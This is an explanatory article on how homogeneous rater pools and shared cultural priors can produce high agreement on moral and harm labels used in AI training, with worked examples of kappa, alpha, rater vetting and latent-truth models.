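# How similar raters and shared cultural assumptions produce agreement on moral labels

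## How moral labels are made and how agreement is scored

Many AI systems learn what counts as harmful, offensive or wrong from labels. A label is a short verdict on one item, such as "hateful" or "not hateful" for an online comment, and the person who assigns it is a rater. Some projects train a small team of raters, while others recruit hundreds through online work platforms. A dataset's raters are called its pool. Developers use the labels to build filters for abusive text, check whether a chatbot's replies are safe and adjust its behavior during training, as Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues describe in *GRASP* (2023).

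Dataset builders can't look up whether a comment is harmful, so they often check their labels by measuring how much the raters agree with one another. They treat high agreement as evidence that the labels are good. The strength of that evidence depends on how people produce the labels and what the agreement scores measure.

### From one comment to a trained model

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus is a collection of about 35,000 tweets on subjects such as protests, elections and a hurricane. Trained raters marked each tweet with any of ten moral categories, such as harm, cheating and betrayal, or as "non-moral". One tweet concerns Freddie Gray, a Black man who died in 2015 after an injury in Baltimore police custody. It states that police beat him, that he was unarmed and that he died that day. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) report in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*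 that harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral received two votes each, and authority and subversion received one each.

A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, usually needs a single label per text. Mokhberian and colleagues used the label that the most raters had chosen and broke ties at random. Four labels tie for the Freddie Gray tweet, so depending on a random draw, it could enter the data as an example of harm or as a text with no moral content.

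They then trained a language model on 70% of the items and tested it on the other 30%. The majority label was both the target the model learned to reproduce in training and the answer they counted as correct in testing. If the majority errs consistently, a model that copies the error is scored as correct.

Mokhberian and colleagues also found that the model scored better on the Twitter corpus after they removed the tweets raters disagreed on most. But they removed those tweets before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test also lost its hardest items, which may explain some of the gain.

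Other projects record the average of the labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, collected 20 labels per item and recorded the share of raters who saw a rule violation, from 0 to 1. A system that removes comments still needs a threshold on that share, and if the threshold is low, a few raters are enough to get a comment removed.

Websites often receive only a number at the end of this process. A well-known example is Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for publishers and moderators. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

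### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs. The measure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between two labels will agree on about half of the items. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that a score of 0% has no useful meaning, since raters who work independently would hardly ever disagree on every item.

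Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed percent agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Cohen's version handles exactly two raters. Fleiss' kappa is a related score for larger numbers.

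Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ratings on a scale as well as yes-or-no verdicts, which explains much of its popularity. It can be calculated by hand from a small invented table.

| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
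|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | not harmful | not harmful | not harmful |
| 3 | harmful | harmful | not harmful |
| 4 | not harmful | not harmful | not harmful |
| 5 | not harmful | not harmful | harmful |

Each comment has three pairs of labels (A with B, A with C, B with C), so the table has 15 pairs. Comments 3 and 5 each have two mismatched pairs. Observed disagreement is therefore 4/15, or 0.267, and percent agreement is 11/15, or 73%.

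The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 15 differ, regardless of which comments they belong to. Six labels are "harmful" and nine are "not harmful", so 6 × 9 = 54 of the 105 possible pairs differ, and Dₑ is 54/105, or 0.514. Alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.514, or 0.48.

The gap between the raw percentage and alpha can be much wider than this. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two raters agree on six of ten items but alpha is only 0.095.

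James is wrong to describe alpha and Cohen's kappa as mathematically equivalent for two raters with complete data. Raters A and C in the table agree on three of five comments, and each calls two comments harmful. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so kappa is 0.17, but alpha is 0.25. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that alpha is more closely related to Scott's pi, which merges the two raters' label frequencies before estimating chance agreement. Alpha and pi converge as the number of items grows.

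The choice of baseline matters when one rater is stricter than another. Suppose C had called comments 1 to 4 harmful and only comment 5 harmless. C would still agree with A on three of the five comments, and alpha would stay at 0.25. But kappa would rise to 0.29, because it subtracts less chance agreement when two raters' habits differ this much. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a reliability measure partly because systematic disagreement can raise it. Alpha also has a weakness when one label is rare, which becomes important once pools are mixed.

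### The customary cut-offs

Researchers usually compare alpha with two values, 0.800 and 0.667. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) follows Krippendorff's textbook in treating data at 0.80 or above as reliable, data between 0.67 and 0.79 as support for tentative conclusions, and anything lower as poor. These cutoffs are conventions rather than mathematical results, and ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, gives required sample sizes for minimums of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900.

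In a small dataset, a single vote can move alpha across a threshold. If rater C had called comment 5 harmless, alpha for the whole table would be 0.72 instead of 0.48, moving it from "poor" to "tentative". Larger datasets have a milder version of this problem. Hayes and Krippendorff analyzed five people's ratings of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale and found an alpha of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70. The 0.76 also depends on treating small differences on the scale as less serious than large ones. When they counted all mismatches equally, alpha fell to 0.48.

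In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the 0.8 rule to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, where researchers look for correlations between hand-labeled variables. To see whether the rule carries over to machine learning, they simulated 3,000 items whose correct labels they knew, corrupted the labels to imitate rater error, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items. They tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

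In the simulation, random errors did little damage. The network did not learn them, and it matched the true labels better than its ordinary test score suggested. But when the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score came out too high because the test labels had the same bias. This could happen even with kappa above 0.8 if the real pattern in the data was weak. The simulation used only one feature and five labels, but the mechanism does not depend on those details, so the type of rater error can matter more than the amount.

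Moral and preference labels often fall far below both cut-offs. Developers often train chatbots by having raters choose the better of two replies. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25 for such choices. Its raters matched the original dataset's labels, each made by a single rater, 59% of the time. The dataset's creators had earlier reported 63%.

### Reliability and construct validity

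If a bathroom scale always shows two kilos too much, someone who steps on it ten times gets the same wrong weight each time. A second scale from the same faulty batch gives that wrong weight too.

Reliability is the extent to which other raters from the same pool would reproduce the labels. Percent agreement, kappa and alpha all measure it. Construct validity is the extent to which the labels measure what they are supposed to record, as defined by a theory, a policy or a named population. Valid labels need some reliability, because labels that change at random don't track anything. But reliable labels can still be invalid, just as a faulty scale can give the same wrong weight every time.

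Weighing a reference kilogram can reveal a faulty scale. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff calls comparison with a trusted standard "accuracy" and ranks it as stronger evidence than agreement. He observes that such standards rarely exist for human judgments of text, so researchers rely on agreement instead. He also lists practices that make agreement deceptively high, including choosing raters who are close acquaintances and letting them discuss how to read the instructions. The score alone does not reveal this problem. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that alpha does not separate systematic bias from random effects. James adds that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the items rather than careless work.

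Two raters can agree on labels that other raters dispute. Gao and Huang reported almost perfect agreement between the two raters of their 2017 hate-speech dataset. For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran gave 96 of the comments, half of them translated into German, to native German speakers fluent in English. The 22 raters who passed every attention check agreed with one another on 64.2% of labels, with a kappa of 0.29. Their majority label matched the original for 71.7% of the comments.

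Part of that disagreement came from raters' inconsistency. When the same people labeled the comments again at least two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answer only 74.5% of the time. The result shows that near-perfect agreement between two people poorly predicted how a different pool would label the comments. It does not prove the original labels wrong, because the new raters also came from another country and worked from minimal instructions.

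### Own opinion or written rule

What counts as a valid label depends on what raters are asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labeling, which invites raters' own opinions, from prescriptive labeling, which asks raters to apply a written rule. An opinion survey needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

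In an experiment to show the contrast, three groups of 20 raters labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Their average percent agreement was 73.9%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 93.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same criteria question with only a short definition, and reached 72.5% and 0.15. The short definition evidently did not displace personal judgment, whereas the detailed guidelines did, at least for these posts.

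When raters apply a rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the rule is unclear, and Röttger and colleagues accept agreement as a useful but noisy measure of quality. If raters are instead giving their own opinions, disagreement may be exactly what the dataset is meant to capture. Röttger and colleagues argue that agreement scores can then show at most how subjective the task is.

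The two overlap somewhat, because written rules leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgment. The labels also depend on how the rule is presented to raters. Balagopalan and colleagues wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, apartment dogs and forum comments. Some raters saw the code and said whether an item broke it. Others said only whether the features prohibited by the code were present, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers worked out the violations from those answers. The feature question produced more violations in all four settings. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Models trained on the feature answers also found too many violations.

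From here on, the main subject is own-opinion labels, because a rater's background can influence them most. The 94% agreement in the group with detailed guidelines is easy to explain, since everyone worked from the same document. Raters who give their own opinion also agree on many items, but without a shared document it is less clear what they are agreeing about.

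## Who the raters are and how pools become alike

Raters who give their own opinion rely on beliefs they held before the task. If most raters in a pool share those beliefs, their labels will often match, so an agreement score depends partly on who is in the pool.

A homogeneous pool has members who are alike in background or beliefs that affect the judgment they have to make. In an example from *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), a rater's politics might not matter much for deciding whether a hotel review is positive or negative, but could matter a lot for labeling expressions of justice and respect in political texts. A pool of people who all vote the same way could therefore be homogeneous for the political texts but not for the hotel reviews.

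### A balanced pool can still be homogeneous

Suppose a project recruits 100 people to label posts about abortion. Half are women, the racial mix matches the country's, and 95 call themselves liberal. The chance that two raters drawn at random belong to the same group is roughly the sum of the squared group shares. That is 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%, for gender and 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, for politics.

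This pool is homogeneous in a way that matters for the task, since political outlook plausibly affects what people find offensive in a post about abortion. A table of the raters' gender and race would not show this.

Raters can share demographic traits, such as age, race, income or country, and they can share beliefs about subjects such as religion or free speech. Selection, the process by which a project recruits, screens and keeps its raters, can make them alike in either way. It can also make them alike in something that nobody records, such as interest in the topic.

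Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) point out in *D3CODE* that people in the same demographic group can hold different values, and warn against reducing differences between raters to demographics. A pool of White women in their thirties could still disagree widely about religion.

Raters who differ in some ways can still be alike in others. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset for testing moral reasoning about hate speech in four languages, had five raters, three women and two men. The two who worked on Portuguese came from different parts of Brazil and belonged to different racial groups. But all five were graduate students, and overall they leaned liberal and came from households with above-average incomes.

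### How recruitment shapes a pool

Many moral datasets come from platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for small payments, so the pool includes only people who have signed up. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) quotes a 2014 review by Paolacci and Chandler, which described these workers as younger, less religious and more liberal than the general population. The mix may have changed since 2014.

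Quotas can correct a skew, but only for the traits they cover. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) used the recruitment platform Prolific to find participants who matched US adults on gender, age and political party. The sample was still 69% White, compared with 58% of US adults, and 6% Hispanic, compared with 19%. Protestants made up 31% of participants, compared with 46% of the population. If the task had been to judge jokes about Christianity, the shortage of Protestants could have mattered more than the party balance.

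Some projects look for raters who care about the subject. The 57 raters for *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a dataset of YouTube comments about celebrity controversies, were 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers. The project sought people interested in "canceling" instead of hiring platform workers. Such raters may notice things that a casual worker would miss, but people with no strong feelings about canceling are probably underrepresented.

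Even a deliberately broad pool has entry requirements. Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and set limits to keep gender and age roughly balanced. Because the comments were in English, they accepted only people who reported a high level of English. In countries where people learn English mainly at school or at work, this requirement probably favors better-educated people.

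### The raters behind four moral datasets

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) collected labels for 44,671 social media posts, including whether each post could offend someone. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) is a large collection of everyday rules, such as "It's bad to smoke", that platform workers wrote and labeled. Both projects published statistics on their raters, and *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) adds the political breakdown of the *Social Bias Frames* raters.

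| | Sap and colleagues | *Social Chemistry 101* |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 55% | 55% |
| Men | 42% | 45% |
| White | 82% | 89% |
| Black | 4% | 7% |
| Politics | 63% liberal, 20% conservative | inferred from home state only |
| Location | US and Canada only | 94% had spent 10 or more years in the US |

Both pools appear balanced by gender but not by race. In the Social Bias Frames data, three raters labeled each post. If posts were assigned at random and each rater labeled about the same number, about 88% of posts would have had no Black rater (0.96³). Conservatives would have been the majority of raters on about 10% of posts, and liberals on about 69%, so a majority vote would rarely show it if conservatives as a group saw some posts differently.

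However, these mostly White and mostly liberal raters did not agree especially well. Their average alpha was 0.45, far below the usual cut-offs, although Sap and colleagues note that an earlier study of toxic language had reported only 0.22. The raters' own views may have affected their labels less because the question asked whether a post could be offensive to anyone, not whether it offended them.

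Some questions in *Social Chemistry 101* depend more directly on the raters' surroundings, such as what portion of people probably agree with a rule, or how much cultural pressure "you (or those you know)" feel about an action. Raters have to think of particular people to answer these, and nearly all of these 137 workers had spent at least a decade in the United States. Their answers may describe American norms well, but they don't measure what people in general think.

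Much less is public about the raters of two other well-known datasets. One is ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its contributors as English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. According to its documentation, the dataset does not identify subpopulations, for example by age or gender.

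*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used two very different pools of raters. For 32,766 personal stories, it took 626,714 verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The voters choose to be there and can read other people's comments before voting, so their votes are not fully independent. For each of 10,000 pairs of actions, five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical one. Wan and colleagues examined five datasets of subjective labels, including these pairs, and found rater demographics for only two, Social Bias Frames and Social Chemistry 101.

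The forum's voters are a sensible pool for predicting what that forum will decide, which is close to how Lourie and colleagues define their task. The votes are weaker evidence of what the wider public thinks.

### Keeping the raters who agree

Projects that pay for labels commonly check how often each person agrees with the others, so that they can exclude people who click at random. Lourie and colleagues vetted their Mechanical Turk workers with MACE, a program that scores each worker's reliability based on agreement with other workers.

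Selecting raters for agreement can remove a minority view from the pool. Suppose ten careful raters label 100 posts as harmful or harmless. They all agree on 70 posts. On the other 30, eight raters see harm and two don't, because their religious views differ from the majority's. On average, each of the eight matches the other nine raters on 93% of labels, while each of the two matches the others on only 73%. If the project keeps the five raters with the highest agreement, all five will come from the majority. Average percent agreement rises from 89% to 100%, although nobody has become more careful.

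The method does catch careless raters. An eleventh rater who chose labels by tossing a coin would match the others about half the time. A cutoff of 60% would remove only that person, but a cutoff of 80% would also remove the two raters with different views.

How much this matters depends on the items. One Scruples pair compares telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers judged the library action less ethical, and politics or religion seem unlikely to divide people over this pair. Another pair compares refusing a survey at a shop with telling a boyfriend that he has no right to dictate who hears about an abortion. Four workers judged the second action less ethical, and one chose the first. If many vetting questions are like the abortion pair, a low score could reflect a worker's values as easily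 as a lack of care.

Trager and colleagues selected raters more intensively for the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, a collection of 16,123 comments with moral labels. They began with 27 undergraduate research assistants, who trained for two months, and training also causes raters to agree. The researchers then picked the top five, based on both how reliably they agreed with others and their commitment to the project. Those five completed the rest of the labeling, with at least three labels for every comment.

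Trager and colleagues warn that a focus on maximizing agreement can inflate it artificially and suppress natural variation in moral judgment. They encouraged raters not to ignore their own beliefs to match others, but choosing raters partly for their agreement works against that goal. The raters leaned liberal in politics and moral values, and their families were wealthier than the average American's. This doesn't show that the selection caused the skew, since a group of undergraduate research assistants may well lean liberal from the start.

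A project can also screen raters by comparing their answers with its own. *Social Chemistry 101* gave workers a quiz on its guidelines and reviewed sample rules they submitted. Workers who passed then wrote rules for a small number of situations, and had every rule checked, before joining the main group. Much of this screening concerned form, such as whether a rule contained both an action and a judgment, so it need not favor any moral view. The risk of favoring one is greater when a project removes people who disagree with its preferred answer to a moral question.

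Davani and colleagues used a safer check. They mixed five plainly inoffensive comments in with the others and removed anyone who called even one of them offensive. Someone who does that is probably not reading, whatever their politics, so the check catches inattention without requiring raters to agree on anything people seriously dispute.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used agreement to select items. For everyday morality, justice and duty, five workers relabeled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. For longer stories from Reddit, they required at least 100 votes with 95% on the same side. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. The remaining labels have high agreement by design, and the filter can only remove items that raters in the pool disagree about. An action that British and North American raters all condemn would stay in the dataset even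 if most people elsewhere accept it.

To check for this, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short everyday-morality example in the test set. The Indian majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. This is good evidence that most of these simple verdicts hold beyond the original pool, but not that the two countries would agree on divisive questions, which the researchers had left out.

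### The raters behind commercial models

Companies that build chatbots often rely on contractors to label data. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The Reddit corpus's raters came from unusually wealthy families, so research and commercial datasets may be skewed in opposite directions on income.

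The survey also found that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with a set time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Like the raters who got only a short definition in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, poorly trained commercial raters may fall back on their own views, even when the company meant them to apply a rule.

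A survey of 160 people who work through many contractors can't show who is in the rater pool for any particular model. Communications Workers of America describes the supply chain as highly opaque, and non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from talking about their jobs.

Published datasets give only partial information about who the raters are. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) describe most datasets for safety and for training on human feedback as geographically homogeneous. They name PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations rated by about 1,300 people born or living in more than ten countries, as a notable exception.

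### Missing records

Saakyan and colleagues examined how often safety datasets record who their raters are. They traced citations from well-known datasets and searched the papers of major AI conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety", which produced 1,062 candidate records. Only eight datasets included both demographic information, such as age and gender, and geographic information, such as country of birth or residence.

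Eight out of 1,062 is not a reporting rate, because the search words were so common that they also matched papers with no new dataset, and datasets with only one kind of information did not count. Still, a broad search by people looking for these records found very few.

Those eight all recorded gender and age, but two left out ethnicity, and only one included the raters' own assessment of their social and economic status. None balanced its raters by both demographics and cultural background. In NLPositionality, one of the eight, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values in international surveys.

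It also matters whether a project publishes each rater's background or only totals for the pool. The *Social Chemistry 101* paper gives demographic percentages, but the public data does not include individual raters' backgrounds. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to get them from the dataset's creators. With only the published information, an outsider can see that 89% of the workers were White but can't check whether White and Black workers labeled the same rule differently.

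Trager and colleagues recorded their raters' income, religion, sexual orientation and politics, among other things. To protect privacy, they share this information only on request. That caution is reasonable because, with just five main raters, a full public profile could easily identify someone.

Records can also be wrong. Saakyan and colleagues note that workers with more than one nationality may report whichever pays the most on a platform. The researchers therefore preferred country of birth when a dataset gave both.

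## When agreement reflects a shared background: the argument and its premises

Reliable labels can still be invalid, and high agreement in a homogeneous pool does little to rule that out. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Agreement supports a label only if the raters' errors are largely independent of one another.
2. People with a common background share assumptions about what is harmful or wrong.
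3. In a homogeneous pool, those assumptions shift the raters' labels for an item in the same direction.
4. Agreement in such a pool therefore can't show whether the labels follow the intended value or the shared assumptions.

The intended value is what a valid label would record, and an error is a label that differs from it. A shared prior is an assumption that members of a group hold before they read the item.

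Suppose every rater in a pool grew up where parents commonly spank their children, and they all say that a post about a spanking does not describe harm to a child. Their answer may be accurate if the label should record what parents in that region think, but they could all be wrong if it should record whether spanking damages children's well-being.

### Independent errors

The classic mathematical case for trusting agreement is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, that each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority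 is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% of the time in a group of eleven.

Raters' errors can be correlated even when the raters work separately. The encyclopedia article *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes if something has influenced all of them, such as shared evidence, shared language and concepts, or even noise or heat in the room. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that shared evidence violates Condorcet's independence condition in perhaps every courtroom, since misleading evidence misleads the whole jury.

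The design of a labeling task can also produce agreement. For *ScopeBench* (2026), a collection of 3,323 cultural norms, three raters said whether they agreed with the label each norm already had. They were unanimous on 97.44% of the norms, but all three had seen the same proposed answer, and the figure covers only norms that had passed a filter for two-thirds agreement.

A shared assumption can limit how much extra raters help, as a small change to Condorcet's example shows. Suppose raters are still right 70% of the time on average, but each has an 80% chance of being right on five-sixths of the posts, and a shared assumption cuts that chance to 20% on the rest. A majority of eleven is now right on 83% of posts instead of 92%, and a thousand more raters would add less than one percentage point. Extra raters make the result worse on the misleading posts, where a single rater is right 20%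 of the time and a majority of eleven is right about 1% of the time.

Two raters are equally likely to agree on both kinds of post. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on the ordinary posts and 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 on the misleading ones.

Requiring independence may be too strict, since pooling many people's judgments often works even though no real group has fully independent errors. *Jury Theorems* describes a 2013 theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that doesn't require full independence. They assume that votes are independent once the common causes are taken into account, and that those causes help voters more often than they mislead them. Under these assumptions, larger groups do better, but only up to a ceiling. If the common causes always either help or mislead, the ceiling is the share of questions on which they help, which is five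 in six in the example.

The objection is right that correlated votes still provide some evidence. How much they provide depends on how often the raters' shared assumptions mislead them, which the agreement score does not measure.

### Do similar people share assumptions?

The effects of religion, politics, nationality, race, gender and age on judgments vary in size and have to be measured. A more basic doubt about the second step is that people with very similar backgrounds can disagree sharply.

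In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. All three had trained in the United States. They spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice examples, then scored each response alone, from 1 to 5, on eight qualities such as empathy and likelihood of harm.

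The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and they treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists differed most over responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least over responses about ADHD.

The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", or how clearly a response dealt with the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist's average score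 was 2.1, and the second's was 3.8.

Much of the negative alpha here probably comes from one psychiatrist applying a stricter standard to almost every response. Alpha counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, so it can be negative even when the raters didn't rank the responses in opposite orders.

Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different specialties and theoretical orientations, so the study can't show how often psychiatrists in general disagree. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so the study can't show whether they would rate it the same way again. But the interviews give clear reasons why their ratings on boundaries differed, and the study shows that similar credentials and shared training don't guarantee agreement.

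The relevant parts of a rater's background can also change from one item to the next. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 online workers judged the fairness of short texts and reported which parts of their identity had felt relevant. Their answers depended on the text, so a rater's religion might matter for one text and being a parent for another.

The argument can still hold despite this disagreement, because it requires only that the raters share a belief relevant to the item. The three psychiatrists had similar training but different beliefs about what a chatbot should tell its users, so they were a mixed pool for that question. If the project had hired three people who all wanted an explicit reminder, agreement on boundaries would probably have been much higher, but it would have been just as unclear whether the reminder should be necessary.

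This reply makes the argument harder to apply, because researchers would have to ask raters about the relevant beliefs or compare their labels with other people's.

### Which way a shared prior pushes

The third step applies to each item separately. Raters who accept spanking might be too lenient on posts about spanking and too strict on posts about children who talk back to their grandparents. These errors could average out to zero across the dataset, but the labels for both topics would still be wrong, and a model trained on them would learn both errors.

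A more serious difficulty is that a common background can give people knowledge. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, note that tennis players would agree with one another about tennis more than non-players would, because they know the answers. They also describe work by the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop. Boster concluded that people who agreed more with others knew more about manioc, and that women knew more than men. Similarly, members of a group that is often insulted may recognize a coded insult that outsiders miss.

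A shared prior can move labels toward the intended value as well as away from it. This is consistent with the argument, which assumes only that the raters' labels shift in the same direction. Similarity among raters therefore doesn't by itself prove that their labels are wrong, and replacing a knowledgeable pool with a more varied one could make some labels worse.

Boster had a further reason to treat agreement as a sign of knowledge. When he repeated the test, the people who had agreed most with the group were the most likely to give the same answers as before. This is good evidence that they weren't guessing, but weaker evidence that they were right, because someone with a firm but mistaken belief will also give the same answer twice.

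### A model of one rating

The argument can be written as a simple model:

rating = intended value + group's severity + group's reading of this item + individual noise

The group's severity is its tendency to be strict or mild on all items. Its reading of the item is the extra shift that its shared priors cause on that item. Individual noise covers everything that differs between raters in the group, including personal opinions and slips of attention.

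Suppose the intended rating for a post about spanking is 6 on a ten-point scale of harm. The raters are lenient in general, which lowers their ratings by 1 point, and they see spanking as ordinary discipline, which lowers their ratings of this post by another 3. Random noise adds 0.5 to one rater's score and subtracts 0.5 from another's, so they give the post 2.5 and 1.5. Their ratings are only 1 point apart, but the average of 2 is 4 points too low.

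If the intended value is instead 3 and the pool has no special view of spanking, the ratings are again 2.5 and 1.5. Any amount can move from the intended value to the group's reading without changing the ratings, so data from one group can't separate the two. Adding more raters from the same pool or applying a better statistical method to the same ratings won't help.

A pool's severity can't be separated from the intended value either. A strict pool labeling mild posts can produce the same ratings as a lenient pool labeling harmful posts. Severity doesn't affect the correlation between the ratings and the intended value, because it shifts every item by the same amount. But if a developer removes every post above a fixed score, severity can change the outcome for many posts.

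To see the effect on reliability, suppose that, across items, the intended value has a variance of 0.4, the group's reading 0.3 and individual noise 0.3, and that all three are independent. The total variance of one person's ratings is then 1.

Two raters from the pool share both the intended value and the group's reading. The reliability of a single rater, which is also the expected correlation between two raters' scores, is therefore

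(0.4 + 0.3) / 1 = 0.70

Averaging the scores of ten raters leaves the shared parts unchanged and divides the noise variance by ten, from 0.3 to 0.03. The reliability of the average is

(0.4 + 0.3) / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.03) = 0.96

But only the 0.4 comes from the intended value. The correlation between the ten-rater average and the intended value is

√(0.4 / 0.73) = 0.74

Although the averaged scores have a high reliability of 0.96, the intended value accounts for only 55% of their variance. Adding an unlimited number of raters would raise the correlation between the scores and the intended value to only 0.76.

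These variances are invented, and the group's reading could be much smaller in a real dataset. Other values show how little the reliability figures reveal about it:

| Variance of intended value | Variance of group's reading | Variance of noise | Reliability, one rater | Reliability, ten raters | Correlation of ten-rater average with intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
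| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

A researcher who saw only the ratings could not tell which row they came from. The ratings' correlation with the intended value can't exceed the square root of their reliability, which here is the square root of 0.96, or 0.98. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, similarly concludes that agreement data can yield direct estimates of accuracy for some rating processes but only upper bounds for others. Low reliability therefore rules out a close match between a single rater's scores and the intended value, while high reliability doesn't establish one. Even when reliability is low, an average over many raters could still be accurate.

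### Recovering the truth from agreement

Some statistical methods go beyond measuring agreement and estimate both the correct labels and each rater's accuracy, without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed one of the best-known methods, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for patient records in which nobody knows the true answer.

The Dawid-Skene model gives each rater a table of error rates, such as how often they call a harmful post harmless. A program starts with provisional labels, often the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. This can produce more accurate labels than a majority vote when some raters are careless.

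The model assumes that raters err independently given an item's true label. A shared prior violates this assumption. Suppose the ten raters from the earlier vetting example all call 40 posts harmful and 30 harmless. On the remaining 30 posts, eight raters wrongly see harm and two correctly see none.

The program starts from the majority vote, which labels 70 posts as harmful. The eight raters then appear perfect, and the other two appear to miss 30 of the 70, or 43%. When the program recalculates the labels, it gives the two even less weight, so the wrong labels remain. The model assigns the correct solution a far lower probability because it would count eight identical errors on a post as eight independent errors.

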